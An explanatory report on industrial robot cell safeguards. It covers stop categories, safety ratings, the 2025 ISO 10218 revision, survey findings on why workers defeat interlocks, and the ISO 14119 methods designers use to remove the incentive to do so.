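# Robot safeguards that keep production running: do they remove the reason to bypass them, and do they still contain a misbehaving planner?

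## Stops, sensors and resets: how a robot cell protects people

An industrial robot is a programmable arm with several motor-driven joints, used in factories to weld, paint, stack boxes and feed other machines. A large one can swing a hundred kilograms at a couple of metres per second, which is enough to kill someone. Integrators, the firms that build robots into working installations, therefore put each robot in a *robot cell*, which consists of the arm, its tool, the machines it serves and the safeguards around them. A safeguard keeps people from the machine's hazards. It is either a guard, which is a physical barrier such as a fence or door, or a protective device, which is a sensor such as a light curtain, laser scanner or pressure mat.

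Safeguards can slow production, and people under pressure to meet output targets sometimes defeat them by bypassing the door switch, moving the sensor or running the robot with the fence open. Engineers have looked for protection that interrupts work less. In some cells the robot slows down before it stops, or restarts on its own once a person has left. In others the light curtain lets pallets through, or software predicts where people are about to walk. All of these modify an ordinary stop, so this section starts with how that works.

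### One stop from beginning to end

In an example cell, a robot stacks boxes on pallets. A fence with a maintenance door runs around three sides. The door is *interlocked*, meaning a switch in the frame breaks a circuit when the door opens, and the robot can't run while that circuit is broken. On some cells, a lock also holds the door shut until the arm has stopped moving. Boxes enter through a gap in the fence. A *light curtain*, two posts with a row of parallel infrared beams between them, spans the gap. A hand or body that interrupts a beam triggers a stop.

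The fourth side is open so that forklifts can collect full pallets, and a *laser scanner* covers the floor there. The scanner sweeps a pulsed beam through a horizontal plane, usually at about shin height, and times the reflections to measure the distance to any object. When the integrator installs it, a technician draws zones on this plane in software. Entry into the protective field stops the robot. A larger warning field often surrounds the protective field, and entry there only slows the robot.

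Now a worker walks in from the open side to straighten a crooked box, and a leg crosses into the protective field. The scanner usually needs more than one sweep with the same result before it reacts, because a speck of dust can cause a single stray reading. It then switches off its two output signals, which run on separate wires and stay on as long as the field is empty and the scanner works. The loss of a signal triggers the stop, so a cut cable or a dead power supply also stops the robot.

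The wires run to the *safety controller*, a small computer separate from the one that runs the production program. Its logic is simple, as it should be, and stops the robot if the signal from the scanner, the curtain or the door is lost. Typically, two processors run the same logic and compare results, and the controller also stops the robot if they disagree.

Then the arm has to stop. Its motors can do most of the braking by pushing against the motion. Each joint normally also has a brake that a spring clamps shut and an electric current holds open, so it closes if the power fails. The worker keeps walking while the scanner, controller and arm respond. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed a person covers 80 centimetres in half a second, so the protective field has to extend well beyond the arm's reach. A formula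 gives the exact distance.

The worker straightens the box and walks out, leaving the field empty. In a conventional cell, the robot stays stopped until somebody presses a reset button outside the cell, at a spot with a view of the whole interior, and then gives a separate start command. The reset is needed because the scanner covers only one plane within the zone that the technician drew, and a second person may have walked through the field and be standing behind it, next to the robot. Some cells have no reset button and restart when the field clears, under conditions that the standards set.

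Most of the production time lost in a stop comes after the robot has braked. The robot stands still while the worker is inside the cell and then walks to the reset button, and afterwards it has to resynchronize with the conveyor.

### Stop categories, and who triggers the stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

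- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors at once. The spring brakes do all the work, the arm may leave its programmed path while it slows, and frequent stops of this kind wear the brakes.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the motors bring the arm to rest under control, usually along its path, and cuts it afterwards.
- **Category 2** is the same controlled stop with the power left on. The motors hold the arm in place, and it can move off again immediately.

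A Category 2 stop disrupts production least but needs the most care for safety, because the arm stays powered and a single fault or stray command could move it while a person is beside it. Engineers pair it with a *monitored standstill*, a function that monitors the joints and cuts the power if they move. This function was previously called a "safety-rated monitored stop"; ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists the change among the new terms of 2025.

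Stops also differ in what starts them. A safeguard triggers a *protective stop* automatically when someone opens the door or enters the field, while a person triggers an *emergency stop* by pressing the red button. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, but a protective stop may also be category 2 if the standstill is monitored. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an emergency stop has to end all hazardous functions of the machine, and a protective stop only those that the protective device is meant to control.

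Operators also use the emergency stop for jobs it isn't meant for, such as shutting down at the end of a shift. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, adds a *normal stop*, which brings the cell to rest safely, for example without dropping the load. According to IBF Solutions, this is partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The normal stop is a small example of a measure meant to change behaviour by giving people a more convenient alternative.

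### What "safety-rated" means

A webcam with person-detection software can also detect a worker and signal a robot to stop. The scanner differs from the webcam in what its manufacturer has shown about failure. Equipment is safety-rated if its makers have built and verified it to a stated reliability for a *safety function*, which is the whole chain that does one protective job. For example, the function that stops the arm when someone enters the field includes the scanner, the safety controller and the part of the robot that removes the power.

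ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades such chains by *performance level* (PL), from a to e. The grade depends mainly on the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. The right-hand column below converts the upper end of each range into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | At worst, one such failure in about |
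|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 year |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 years |

ISO 13849-1 also takes a safety function's structure into account, using categories that are unrelated to stop categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the function, which is why the wires and processors are doubled. A related standard uses a parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), and SIL 2 corresponds roughly to PL d.

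The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d with category 3 for almost all safety functions. The 2025 edition instead sets a default for each function. According to the excerpt that IBF Solutions gives, a protective stop needs PL d or SIL 2, as does the reduced-speed function, which limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1. A plausible reason is that the emergency stop is a backup, used when something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed, while a protective stop has to work every time a person walks in. A designer may depart from a default only after a fuller risk assessment with more paperwork.

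The grade doesn't count failures that stop the robot for no reason, because they are classed as safe. A chain can therefore reach PL d and still frustrate the people who work with it. The figure also covers only failures of the chain itself. It doesn't measure whether the technician drew the field large enough, and it no longer applies once somebody has defeated the door switch.

### The planner and the layer beneath it

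Here, *planner* means whatever chooses the robot's motions. In most factories, it is a fixed program that makes the arm repeat a series of positions an engineer has stored. In other cells, it is software that works out motions as it goes, for instance from camera images, and may be a learned model such as a neural network. The planner sends target positions or speeds to the robot's ordinary controller, which turns them into motor currents.

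The safety layer sits beneath the planner, on its own safety-rated hardware. It reads the joint positions, the scanner, the curtain and the door, and compares them with limits that the integrator set when commissioning the cell. The table of contents of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) lists clauses on several kinds of limit, including monitoring speed and standstill, limiting the time and distance the arm needs to stop, and using software to confine the arm to part of its reach. If a measured value exceeds its limit, the safety layer stops the arm, whatever the planner has commanded. In a sound design, the planner cannot change the limits.

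When a person enters the warning field, the ordinary controller, which has no safety rating, slows the arm. The safety layer, which runs on safety-rated hardware, measures the arm's speed and triggers a protective stop if the arm is still moving too fast after a set time.

This split is why a learned planner can be used in a factory cell. Where the limits cover a hazard, protecting people doesn't depend on the planner's reliability, so nobody has to show that a neural network produces fewer than one dangerous command in a million hours, which would be extremely hard. But the safety layer only compares numbers and has no model of the task. An arm can stay within every limit and still put a heavy box down on the edge of a pallet, so that the box falls. The limits also protect people only if they are well chosen. If an integrator shrinks a protective field to save time, the layer enforces the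 smaller field just as strictly.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

ISO 10218 has two parts, Part 1 for robot makers and Part 2 for the people who build robots into applications and cells. New editions of both appeared in February 2025, the first revision since 2011, after close to eight years of work by experts from more than 20 countries, according to *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) by IDEC, which makes safety components. By ANSI's count, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

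The change that people outside the field are most likely to encounter is that neither part of the ISO standard uses the term "collaborative robot" any longer. Vendors sell small, light arms as "collaborative robots" or cobots, and buyers tend to conclude that such an arm is safe to stand next to. ISO's position is that only an *application* can be verified and validated as collaborative, because even a gentle arm is dangerous with a knife in its gripper.

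Most of the rules for collaborative work, which used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016, are now in Part 2. They cover three techniques. In hand-guided control, an operator leads the arm by hand. Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance between person and robot for the robot to stop before contact. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below injury thresholds, with different limits for a body part that the robot clamps and one that it pushes aside. The contents list of CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of Part 2, labels the annex on separation distance as normative, meaning binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, and the annex with the contact limits as informative.

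Each part of the standard now lists safety functions explicitly in a normative annex, which is about twenty pages long in Part 2. (IBF Solutions calls this annex informative, but the standard's own contents list marks it as normative.) Part 1 also divides robots into two classes by mass, force and speed. Class I covers weak robots, which need only less demanding controls, usually PL b. The great majority of robots fall into Class II.

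Cybersecurity is also new, covered, in Part 1's words, "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The requirement matters for the planner because the one-way relation between planner and safety layer holds only while nobody can tamper with the limits from outside. The clause takes up less than a page in either part, with some further instructions for the handbook. No clause heading in either part mentions artificial intelligence.

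### Where the standard applies

In the European Union, the new edition has had legal weight for only a month. CEN, the European standards committee, approved the text in January 2025, but a European standard gives manufacturers a formal advantage only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) did this on 7 September 2026. Since then, authorities presume that a robot cell built to the standard meets the Machinery Directive requirements that the standard covers.

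This arrangement ends on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive and the list of cited standards lapses. The Commission is preparing a new list, which IBF Solutions expects before the end of 2026, with the vast majority of the current standards on it. According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a trade association's account of an April meeting with the Commission, officials are checking standards for gaps on AI-based safety functions, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, and will attach restrictions when they cite standards that have gaps. ISO 10218 is an obvious candidate for restrictions because it has only one page on cybersecurity and no clause on AI, though CECE names no particular standard.

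The United States has adopted both parts of ISO 10218 in full as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which replaces the 2012 edition. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the industry body behind the US standard, added a third part that has no ISO counterpart. The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026) dates the approval of Parts 1 and 2 to 21 August 2025 and that of Part 3 to 7 October. Part 3 is for the users of robot cells. This matters because ISO 10218 is written mainly for those who design and build cells, while the people who defeat safeguards mostly work in them. In both the United States and Europe, the standard is formally voluntary, so a manufacturer may show by other means that a cell is safe.

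Every safeguard designed to protect people with less lost production changes some part of the chain from scanner to reset button. The protective field may change size with the robot's speed, the light curtain may let a pallet through without stopping the robot, or the robot may restart without a button press. Do fewer people bypass the safeguards when a factory installs such a design? And if the planner sends a bad command while somebody is inside the cell, does the robot still slow down or stop in time?

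## How often safeguards are defeated, and why

Many machine doors have a two-part switch, with the body on the frame and a metal tongue on the door. Closing the door pushes the tongue into the body, which lets the machine run. A worker can unscrew the tongue, leave it in the body, and run the machine with the door open. This is one of the most common ways to defeat a safeguard, meaning to make it ineffective so that people use the machine without the protection its designer intended.

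Whether safeguards that keep production running would stop people bypassing them depends on how common bypassing is and what people gain from it. German accident statistics don't record whether someone had defeated a safeguard before an accident. When the German statutory accident insurers studied the question in 2003, they considered inspecting every firm but decided to ask people instead. The metal industry alone had about 133,000 member firms, and an inspector sees the true state of a machine only if the firm cooperates.

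### The estimates

Respondents to a survey in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) estimated that people had defeated nearly 37% of safeguards, permanently or temporarily. The survey was the more general of the study's two questionnaires. It went to people who worked in metalworking firms or inspected them, many of whom were attending courses at the insurers' training centres in 2004. About 65% of the 940 respondents were insurers' inspectors or firms' safety specialists, and the rest were other course participants from the shop floor or management. The firms' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

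The insurers' umbrella body, now called DGUV, ran a shorter survey between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety professionals with more than ten years' experience. They estimated that safeguards are defeated on 27.2% of machines, with 17.2% defeated only while someone does a particular job and 10% defeated permanently. DGUV considers the permanent cases especially dangerous because people may work at such a machine without knowing this. In the 2006 study, 5% of operators didn't know that their machine had a defeated safeguard.

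The 37% and 27% figures can't be compared directly, because the older one is a share of safeguards and the newer one a share of machines. If someone bypasses the switch on one of a machine's four doors, that counts as a quarter of its safeguards but as the whole machine. The 2006 study also covered metalworking, while the later survey covered all trade and industry and found large differences between sectors: 39.6% of machines in wood and metal firms, 23.6% in the sector that combines energy, textiles, electrical goods and media products, and 22.4% in the chemical industry. The share was higher in small firms (37.1%) than in large ones (23.1%).

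Both headline rates also summarize personal estimates, which DGUV notes varied widely. The rates may be too low because people can undo most defeats quickly, so an inspector may miss them, and a bypass in the control software is hard to see at all. They may be too high because DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media advertising, and people who answer a questionnaire about defeated safeguards have probably encountered some. The data don't show which error is larger. The survey report also contains at least one mistake, since it states that everyone who found defeat at least sometimes tolerable worked in a small firm, but those people made up 18.6% of respondents and small firms supplied only 14%.

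The uncertainty tends to disappear in the retelling. Ralf Apfeld, who worked on the 2006 study, wrote in KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) that it "has shown" a defeat rate of around 37%, and the introduction to the later survey describes the figure in much the same way. (KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardization.)

The survey's questions about events gave more reliable answers than its questions about percentages. About a quarter of respondents (25.7%) knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard in a firm they worked for or supervised, and another 27.1% knew of a near accident. Half (50.7%) knew of a case where a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. These answers don't give a rate either, since a respondent who supervises fifty firms has more chances to hear of a case than one who works in a single plant, but they make it hard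 to believe that the practice is rare.

### What people gain by it

The other questionnaire of 2006 was much more detailed and concerned individual machines. Inspectors took it on routine visits and filled it in, ideally with the operator, whenever they found a defeated safeguard or an employee pointed one out. They returned 202 completed questionnaires. Most of the machines were machining centres, presses and computer-controlled lathes and mills, and 58% dated from 1995 or later, so the problem was not limited to old equipment.

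Every machine in this sample had a defeated safeguard, so we cannot use the sample to estimate how often safeguards are defeated. It also has no comparison group, so if operators complained that a guard blocked their view, we don't know how many operators with intact guards would have made the same complaint.

Time is the most common reason people give for defeating safeguards. In the general questionnaire, 43% of the spontaneous answers about motives concerned faster work, pressure to perform, or higher output. Operators at the 202 machines also named a quicker process most often (23%), followed by clearing faults more efficiently (8%) and setting up faster (7%).

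But a blocked view also mattered a great deal. The 2006 report gives two figures for the share of operators who named a better view as the benefit of defeating the safeguard, about a quarter in one chapter and 12% in another. Respondents also rated how far the safeguard hindered work, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly), and restricted view scored 2.6, slower work 2.01 and interruptions to the process 1.98. When asked what change to the machine would remove the wish to defeat the safeguard, about 11% wanted a better view and over 8% wanted an additional operating mode. These results count against the idea that safeguards only need to stop slowing work down, because a door that unlocks and relocks instantly still hides the cutting tool.

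Apfeld and colleagues found that, of the machines on which people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or setting up, roughly 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do that work with the safeguard in place. For example, a setter may need to watch the tool approach the workpiece on a machine that won't move while the door is open. The setter must either defeat the switch or leave the work undone, so a faster restart would be little help.

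In the survey of 2020 to 2022, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearing among the jobs for which people most often defeat safeguards, followed by setting up and adjusting (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Each of these jobs requires someone to get close to the machine and often to see it move. People have less reason to open the door during ordinary production, when the machine runs by itself and the operator stands outside.

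A British study found similar motives by a different method. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned its laboratory to find out why people defeat interlocks on CNC machines, which are computer-controlled machine tools that cut metal. The qualitative study drew on interviews with operators, supervisors and managers in a small sample of small and medium-sized firms. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* (RR974) lists the jobs most often involved as setting, proving (a first run of a new program to check it), removing swarf (metal shavings) and deburring (taking off the sharp edges left by cutting). Interviewees regarded defeat as the norm. Interlocks were often defeated on "semi-CNC" machines, typically manual machines with computer control added later.

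*How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* gives the fullest description of the motives, though Procter, who wrote it, runs a company that makes guards and so has an interest in presenting better guards as the cure. Operators told the researchers that they couldn't see the process well enough, especially while setting up, and that swarf soon scratched the clear panels. Some workpieces were too large or awkward to fit behind the guard, which made using it impractical for a single part or a short run. Others said they got more done by clearing swarf while the machine ran, or by deburring one side of a part while the machine cut the other. Some thought the guards were there to protect the machine's designer from legal trouble.

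HSE warns that the research is small-scale and may not hold for CNC users across British engineering, so it can't be used to estimate how often safeguards are defeated. Its agreement with the German work is useful mainly because the researchers let operators explain themselves at length, which a tick-box survey doesn't allow.

### Quick to do, and left in place

Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average in the German sample of 202 machines, and about three quarters of the defeats did not require major effort such as making or buying a tool or key. Besides the trick with the tongue, people bridged the switch electrically or removed it.

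Suppose that defeating a door's safeguard takes twelve minutes, the machine jams six times a shift, and reaching in through the open door saves one minute per jam. The operator recovers the twelve minutes after two shifts and saves time from then on. If the machine jams once a week, recovering them takes twelve weeks, and many people wouldn't bother. The motive therefore depends on how often the safeguard interrupts work as well as on how long each interruption lasts, and a design that removes most interruptions could matter more than one that slightly shortens each of them.

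In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown people how to defeat the safeguard, and in ten cases the machine came with the means to do so, such as a key or a code. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards during commissioning or servicing.

The most important finding for a safety engineer is probably that people who defeated a safeguard for one particular job left it defeated for automatic running in 69% of cases, even though respondents thought more than 90% of the defeats were quick to reverse. A safeguard defeated for an hour of setting can therefore leave the next shift running production without protection.

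Suppose a new sensor designed to keep production going doesn't interrupt normal running but still stops the robot every time a technician leans in to free a stuck part. The technician has a reason to bypass it for that job and, if technicians still behave as they did in 2004, will often leave the bypass in place afterwards. The sensor could then be disabled all the time, even if it got in the way only 5% of the time.

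Some defeats also end in injury. SafeWork SA (2023), South Australia's workplace regulator, described a worker who broke several ribs when a CNC machine trapped them. Someone had overridden the machine's door switch with a home-made metal key. In the German sample, 27 accidents and 13 near accidents had happened at the 202 machines, although Apfeld and colleagues caution that defeat did not necessarily cause all of them.

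### Why the habit lasts

Psychologists on the German team explained the behaviour by its consequences, since people repeat what benefits them and stop doing what brings them trouble. Defeating a safeguard immediately gives the operator a faster job, a clear view or a less awkward posture, and trouble seldom follows. In almost 60% of the 202 cases, the firm tolerated the defeat, and in about 14% it expected operators to work that way. Working with the safeguard in place is annoying immediately, and nobody notices the benefit because it is an accident that doesn't happen.

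Punishment could change this balance, and many respondents in the German study called for clearer rules and checks on whether people followed them. But it may not be enough, because inspectors visit only occasionally while workers deal with jammed parts every day. Dyson (2015), in *Machinery interlock standard changes*, reports that in HSE's experience defeat often recurs within the same firms, and cites anecdotal evidence that it may continue despite enforcement action.

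Apfeld and colleagues asked operators, and inspectors or safety specialists, to rate the hazard created by defeating a safeguard, from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). The operators' average was 2.53 and the professionals' was 4.23. More than half of the professionals rated the hazard high or very high, compared with only 9% of the operators. They attribute the gap to experience, because someone who has worked at an open machine a thousand times without injury comes to think that nothing will ever happen. Only 3% of the operators saw defeat as a sporting challenge. Most thought that what they were doing was safe, and over 80% didn't feel unsafe while doing it.

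Both groups could be reporting their own experience accurately, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a machine with a defeated safeguard causes one injury in every fifty years of running, on average. An operator who spends ten years at one such machine has about an 80% chance of never seeing an injury there. An inspector responsible for 500 such machines hears of about ten injuries a year. Even a sensible operator can't learn much about rare injuries from a single machine.

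The data don't prove that uneventful use lowers the sense of danger. The researchers questioned people only once, after the safeguards had been defeated, so the operators who defeated them may have been those who saw little danger to begin with. The study also treats the inspectors' rating as roughly the true hazard, but inspectors may overestimate it because they deal with accidents throughout their careers. The British interviews do fit the German explanation. According to Procter, operators generally knew the hazards but believed their experience let them work safely without guards, for instance by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly.

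HSE's researchers sorted the influences on operators into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing, terms familiar from public health. Roughly, these are what people believe beforehand, what makes a bypass possible, and what happens after it. An operator's confidence in their own skill would be predisposing, a switch that any dummy key can operate would be enabling, and a manager who ignores the bypass would be reinforcing.

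A safeguard that interrupts work for less time reduces the reward for defeating it, which is a large part of the motive, but the switch is just as easy to fool and managers can still ignore defeats. It may also lower people's sense of danger if they get used to a robot that only slows down when they come near, though none of these studies tested this. The standards require designers to address both the motive and the means of defeating a safeguard, and the German work suggests that addressing only one is not enough.

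### What carries over to robot cells

These numbers come mostly from machine tools and presses, and the headline rates don't separate out robot cells. How far the findings apply to robots is a matter of judgement.

The ease of defeat probably carries over to robot cells, at least fenced ones, because the door in a robot fence can have the same kind of switch as the door of a lathe. Fault clearing should carry over too. In the palletizing cell described earlier, a dropped or crooked box is the sort of small fault that sends someone inside. The view of the process is likely to matter less, because a robot usually works behind wire mesh or in the open, with no scratched panel between the operator and the work. If so, time would make up a larger share of the motive in robot cells than in machine tools, which would favor designs that save time. But many of these designs rely on sensors such as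 light curtains and scanners, which both German surveys found are already the type of safeguard people defeat least.

In a 2025 study, Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus of the German research organization Fraunhofer surveyed German system integrators, who build robot cells, about collaborative robots. According to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), 75% of the respondents said that safety-related standards limit the performance these robots can achieve. They most often named ISO/TS 15066 (45.8%), the older specification for collaborative work. Of the implementation problems they reported, 43.8% related directly to the risk assessment, which they considered slow and largely subjective.

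Bajrami and colleagues don't give the number of respondents, and they are not independent observers, since Werner Kraus is an author of both works. A separate, broader survey of 203 automation professionals across Europe, Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), also lists risk assessment as a critical bottleneck.

The 75% figure is weak evidence about whether operators defeat safeguards, because the survey asked integrators what they think of the rules, not whether anyone in the finished cell bypasses a scanner. Integrators also don't operate the cells they build. An integrator who says that a standard limits performance may mean that the robot has to move slowly near people, that it needs a large empty zone around it, or that the paperwork makes a project unprofitable. Only some of these make the operator lose time.

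It does show that pressure to weaken protection can start well before an operator arrives. An integrator who finds the required zone too large can, for example, choose optimistic values for the robot's stopping distance or draw the protective field as small as the paperwork allows. No survey of defeated switches would record these choices, and an inspector who checks the door switch and the scanner would find nothing wrong.

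Of the same integrators, 66% expected safety-relevant data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought a data-based reassessment of a running cell worthwhile. Bajrami and colleagues also met reluctance when they offered factories a method for resizing protective fields. The two participating companies hesitated to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Safeguards that annoy people from the first day may therefore stay unchanged for years, even when a fix is known.

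## What the standards require designers to do about the motive to defeat

A designer can remove much of the motive to defeat a safeguard before anyone uses the machine, for example by adding a slow mode for jobs that people can only do with the door open. Designers who follow ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, have to work out what people would gain by defeating an interlock and try to remove that gain. If they can't, they have to make the interlock harder to defeat.

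In an amendment to the first edition of the standard, ISO (2007) mentioned in a note that alternative operating modes can avoid the temptation to defeat a device. The second edition, published in 2013, added a method for assessing that temptation. IFA, the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, had developed the method from the results of the 2006 study and now also offers it as a web application, DGUV's *MaSeM*.

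### The order of the steps

The designer first takes basic measures that apply to any interlock, such as fastening the switch properly, and then assesses the motive to defeat it. Görnemann (2016), who works for the safety sensor maker SICK, describes this order for the standard's 2013 edition in *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119*. A flow chart in *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster by Pilz, another maker of safety components, shows the same order.

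For the assessment, the designer fills in a table with a row for each task. The version on Pilz's poster lists nine tasks, including test runs, setting up, removing swarf and clearing faults. The designer marks the operating modes, such as automatic running, set-up or service, in which people would do each task, and then records whether the task is permissible in those modes and whether it is possible without defeating the safeguard.

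If both answers are yes, the designer rates eleven possible benefits of defeating the safeguard, such as speed, a better view and less walking, as 0 (no benefit), + (slight) or ++ (clear). The person answering should know how to operate the machine and should consider what would become easier without the safeguard. The ratings lead to one of three levels. IFA explains the method in DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011).

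| Incentive to defeat | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Every benefit has a 0 | No need for changes. If people defeat the safeguard anyway, the cause isn't the machine's design |
| Present | At least one benefit has a + or ++ | The designer should look for improvements |
| High | The task takes place in a mode not meant for it, or is impossible without defeating the safeguard | The machine is unsafe, and the manufacturer may not put a CE mark on it |

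According to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, companies must not operate a machine that gives people a high incentive to defeat its safeguards. The CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, has been a poor guide to that incentive, since half of the machines with defeated safeguards in the 2006 study carried one.

The institute rates each safeguard separately, and the worst rating for any one task counts for the whole safeguard. It doesn't allow averaging over tasks because someone who defeats a switch for a rare job may never restore it.

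The next step is to remove the benefit of bypassing the safeguard. If people need to reach in often, DGUV suggests a light curtain instead of a door. If they need to see the machine move while they set it up, a drive with a safety-rated speed limit can let it run slowly with the door open. If they must adjust the machine while it runs, SVLFG, Germany's social insurer for agriculture, suggests moving the adjusting devices outside the danger zone or adding electronic fine adjustment. Better lighting or a larger window may be enough if the only complaint is the view. After each change, the designer reassesses the incentive and uses the additional hardening measures only for any incentive that remains.

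### One jam, assessed twice

Suppose a crushed box is wedged between the gripper and the conveyor in the palletizing cell described earlier. A technician has to move the arm about 20 centimetres to free it while watching the box, but the door interlock prevents the arm from moving at all when the door is open. The technician therefore goes in to look, comes out, closes the door, moves the arm from the panel outside and goes back in to check, perhaps several times.

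In a second version of the cell, the technician can select a set-up mode, open the door and take a hand-held control inside. The arm moves only while the technician holds an enabling switch half pressed, and it stops if they let go or clench their hand. The safety layer also stops the arm if it exceeds 250 millimetres per second. Moving 20 centimetres at that speed takes less than a second, so the limit barely slows this job.

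The ratings below are illustrative, and another engineer might change several of them.

| Benefit of defeating the door interlock | Door interlock only | With monitored slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, more convenient | ++ | + |
| Faster, more output | ++ | + |
| Room for larger workpieces | 0 | 0 |
| Greater precision | + | 0 |
| Better view | ++ | 0 |
| Better hearing of the process | 0 | 0 |
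| Less physical effort | 0 | 0 |
| Less walking | ++ | 0 |
| Freedom of movement | + | + |
| Smoother flow of movement | + | 0 |
| No interruption | ++ | + |
| Incentive | Present | Present |

The slow mode removes most of the benefit of bypassing the interlock. The remaining benefit comes from avoiding the enabling switch, which occupies one hand, and from not having to stop and restart production. The incentive level still stays at "present", because a single + has the same effect on it as eleven ++ ratings. The slow mode would change the level only if the first cell had no panel for moving the arm from outside. The job would then be impossible with the interlock working, so the incentive would be high without the slow mode and present with it.

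In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, Tomei (2012), a Canadian safety engineer, suggests a finer scale. Designers would score each benefit, set an acceptable score and also check the total, since several small benefits can add up to a real incentive. If + counts as 1 and ++ as 2, the door alone scores 13 and the slow mode 4, which is closer to how the two cells would feel to the technician. Neither version accounts for how often the job comes up.

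The EU Machinery Directive also sets conditions for running a machine with a guard open. Selecting a mode that allows this must disable all other modes, and the machine may make hazardous movements only while someone holds a control and only under reduced risk, for instance at low speed. DGUV's guide for designers, *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), adds that manufacturers must make it difficult or impossible to misuse such a mode for regular production. A speed limit of 250 millimetres per second partly achieves this, because nobody would meet an output target at that speed.

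### Making defeat harder

ISO 14119 deals with defeat by simple means. The final draft of the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines this as defeat that a person could foreseeably achieve by hand or with easily available objects, such as coins, tape, wire, screwdrivers and spare actuators. (The actuator is the part on the door that operates the switch, such as the metal tongue.) The definition doesn't cover building a special electronic device to fool the switch.

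As additional measures, the designer can mount the switch out of reach, shield it or hide it, so that nobody can get at it with the door open, or use a coded actuator, which works only with matching switches. The coding level is low with up to nine possible codes, medium with 10 to 1,000, and high with more than 1,000. All tongues for a given model of switch may be identical, in which case a spare tongue will also work the switch. A highly coded switch might instead read a radio tag on the door and accept no other tag.

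Coding helps only if the actuator stays on the door, so the designer also has to fix it there permanently, for example with welding, glue or one-way screws. According to Pilz, its highly coded switches need only this permanent fixing, while those with low or medium coding also need either monitoring or a position that is hidden or out of reach.

Monitoring compares the switch's signal with the rest of the machine. If the operator must open the door to change a pallet, but the switch has signaled a closed door through three pallet changes, the controller can treat this as a fault and stop the machine. The controller can also require someone to open the door as a test, and let the machine run again only if the signal changes. A second switch of a different kind allows a similar comparison.

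One requirement takes away the time that defeat saves. Some doors have an electromagnetic lock, which a strong person can pull open without breaking it. Görnemann explains that after someone does this, the machine must not resume hazardous movement straight away, and that a designer can meet the requirement by blocking a restart for ten minutes. The delay is meant to hold up work for as long as repairing a broken mechanical lock would.

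Hardening comes second because it leaves the motive to defeat the safeguard in place. If it raised the time needed to defeat the switch in the earlier example from twelve minutes to two hours, the operator would recover that time after twenty shifts instead of two. The machine may run for 20 or 30 years. The operator may also find a way that the designer didn't foresee, such as changing the wiring further along. And if a job is impossible with the safeguard working, a switch that nobody could defeat would prevent the job from being done.

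Hardening also depends on the machine builder. DGUV notes that switch manufacturers supply single-use screws for the actuator but that machine manufacturers usually don't use them. Hardening is still worth doing because people may defeat a safeguard for a small benefit if it takes little time or material.

### A trial in four companies

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) reports a trial of an extended version of the assessment. The spreadsheet lists 72 possible incentives, including habit, time pressure and managers who tolerate defeat. Five safety practitioners used it to assess 18 machines and 37 activities in four companies with 60 to 700 employees: a maker of industrial equipment, a steel firm, a horticultural firm and a paper firm.

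The practitioner first records whether people already bypass the safeguard, then rates each incentive as 0, + or ++. The spreadsheet turns the answers into a probability level of low, moderate, significant or high.

All four companies called the resulting levels accurate for their workplace. Three found the tool easy to use, and three found it useful for identifying incentives. The equipment maker didn't, and the researchers concluded that the tool suits factories that run machines better than firms that build them. Of the three companies that answered, two thought the tool appropriate for estimating the probability of bypassing, and the paper firm did not. All three that answered thought it useful for preventing bypassing, but this was their opinion, not a count of bypasses before and after.

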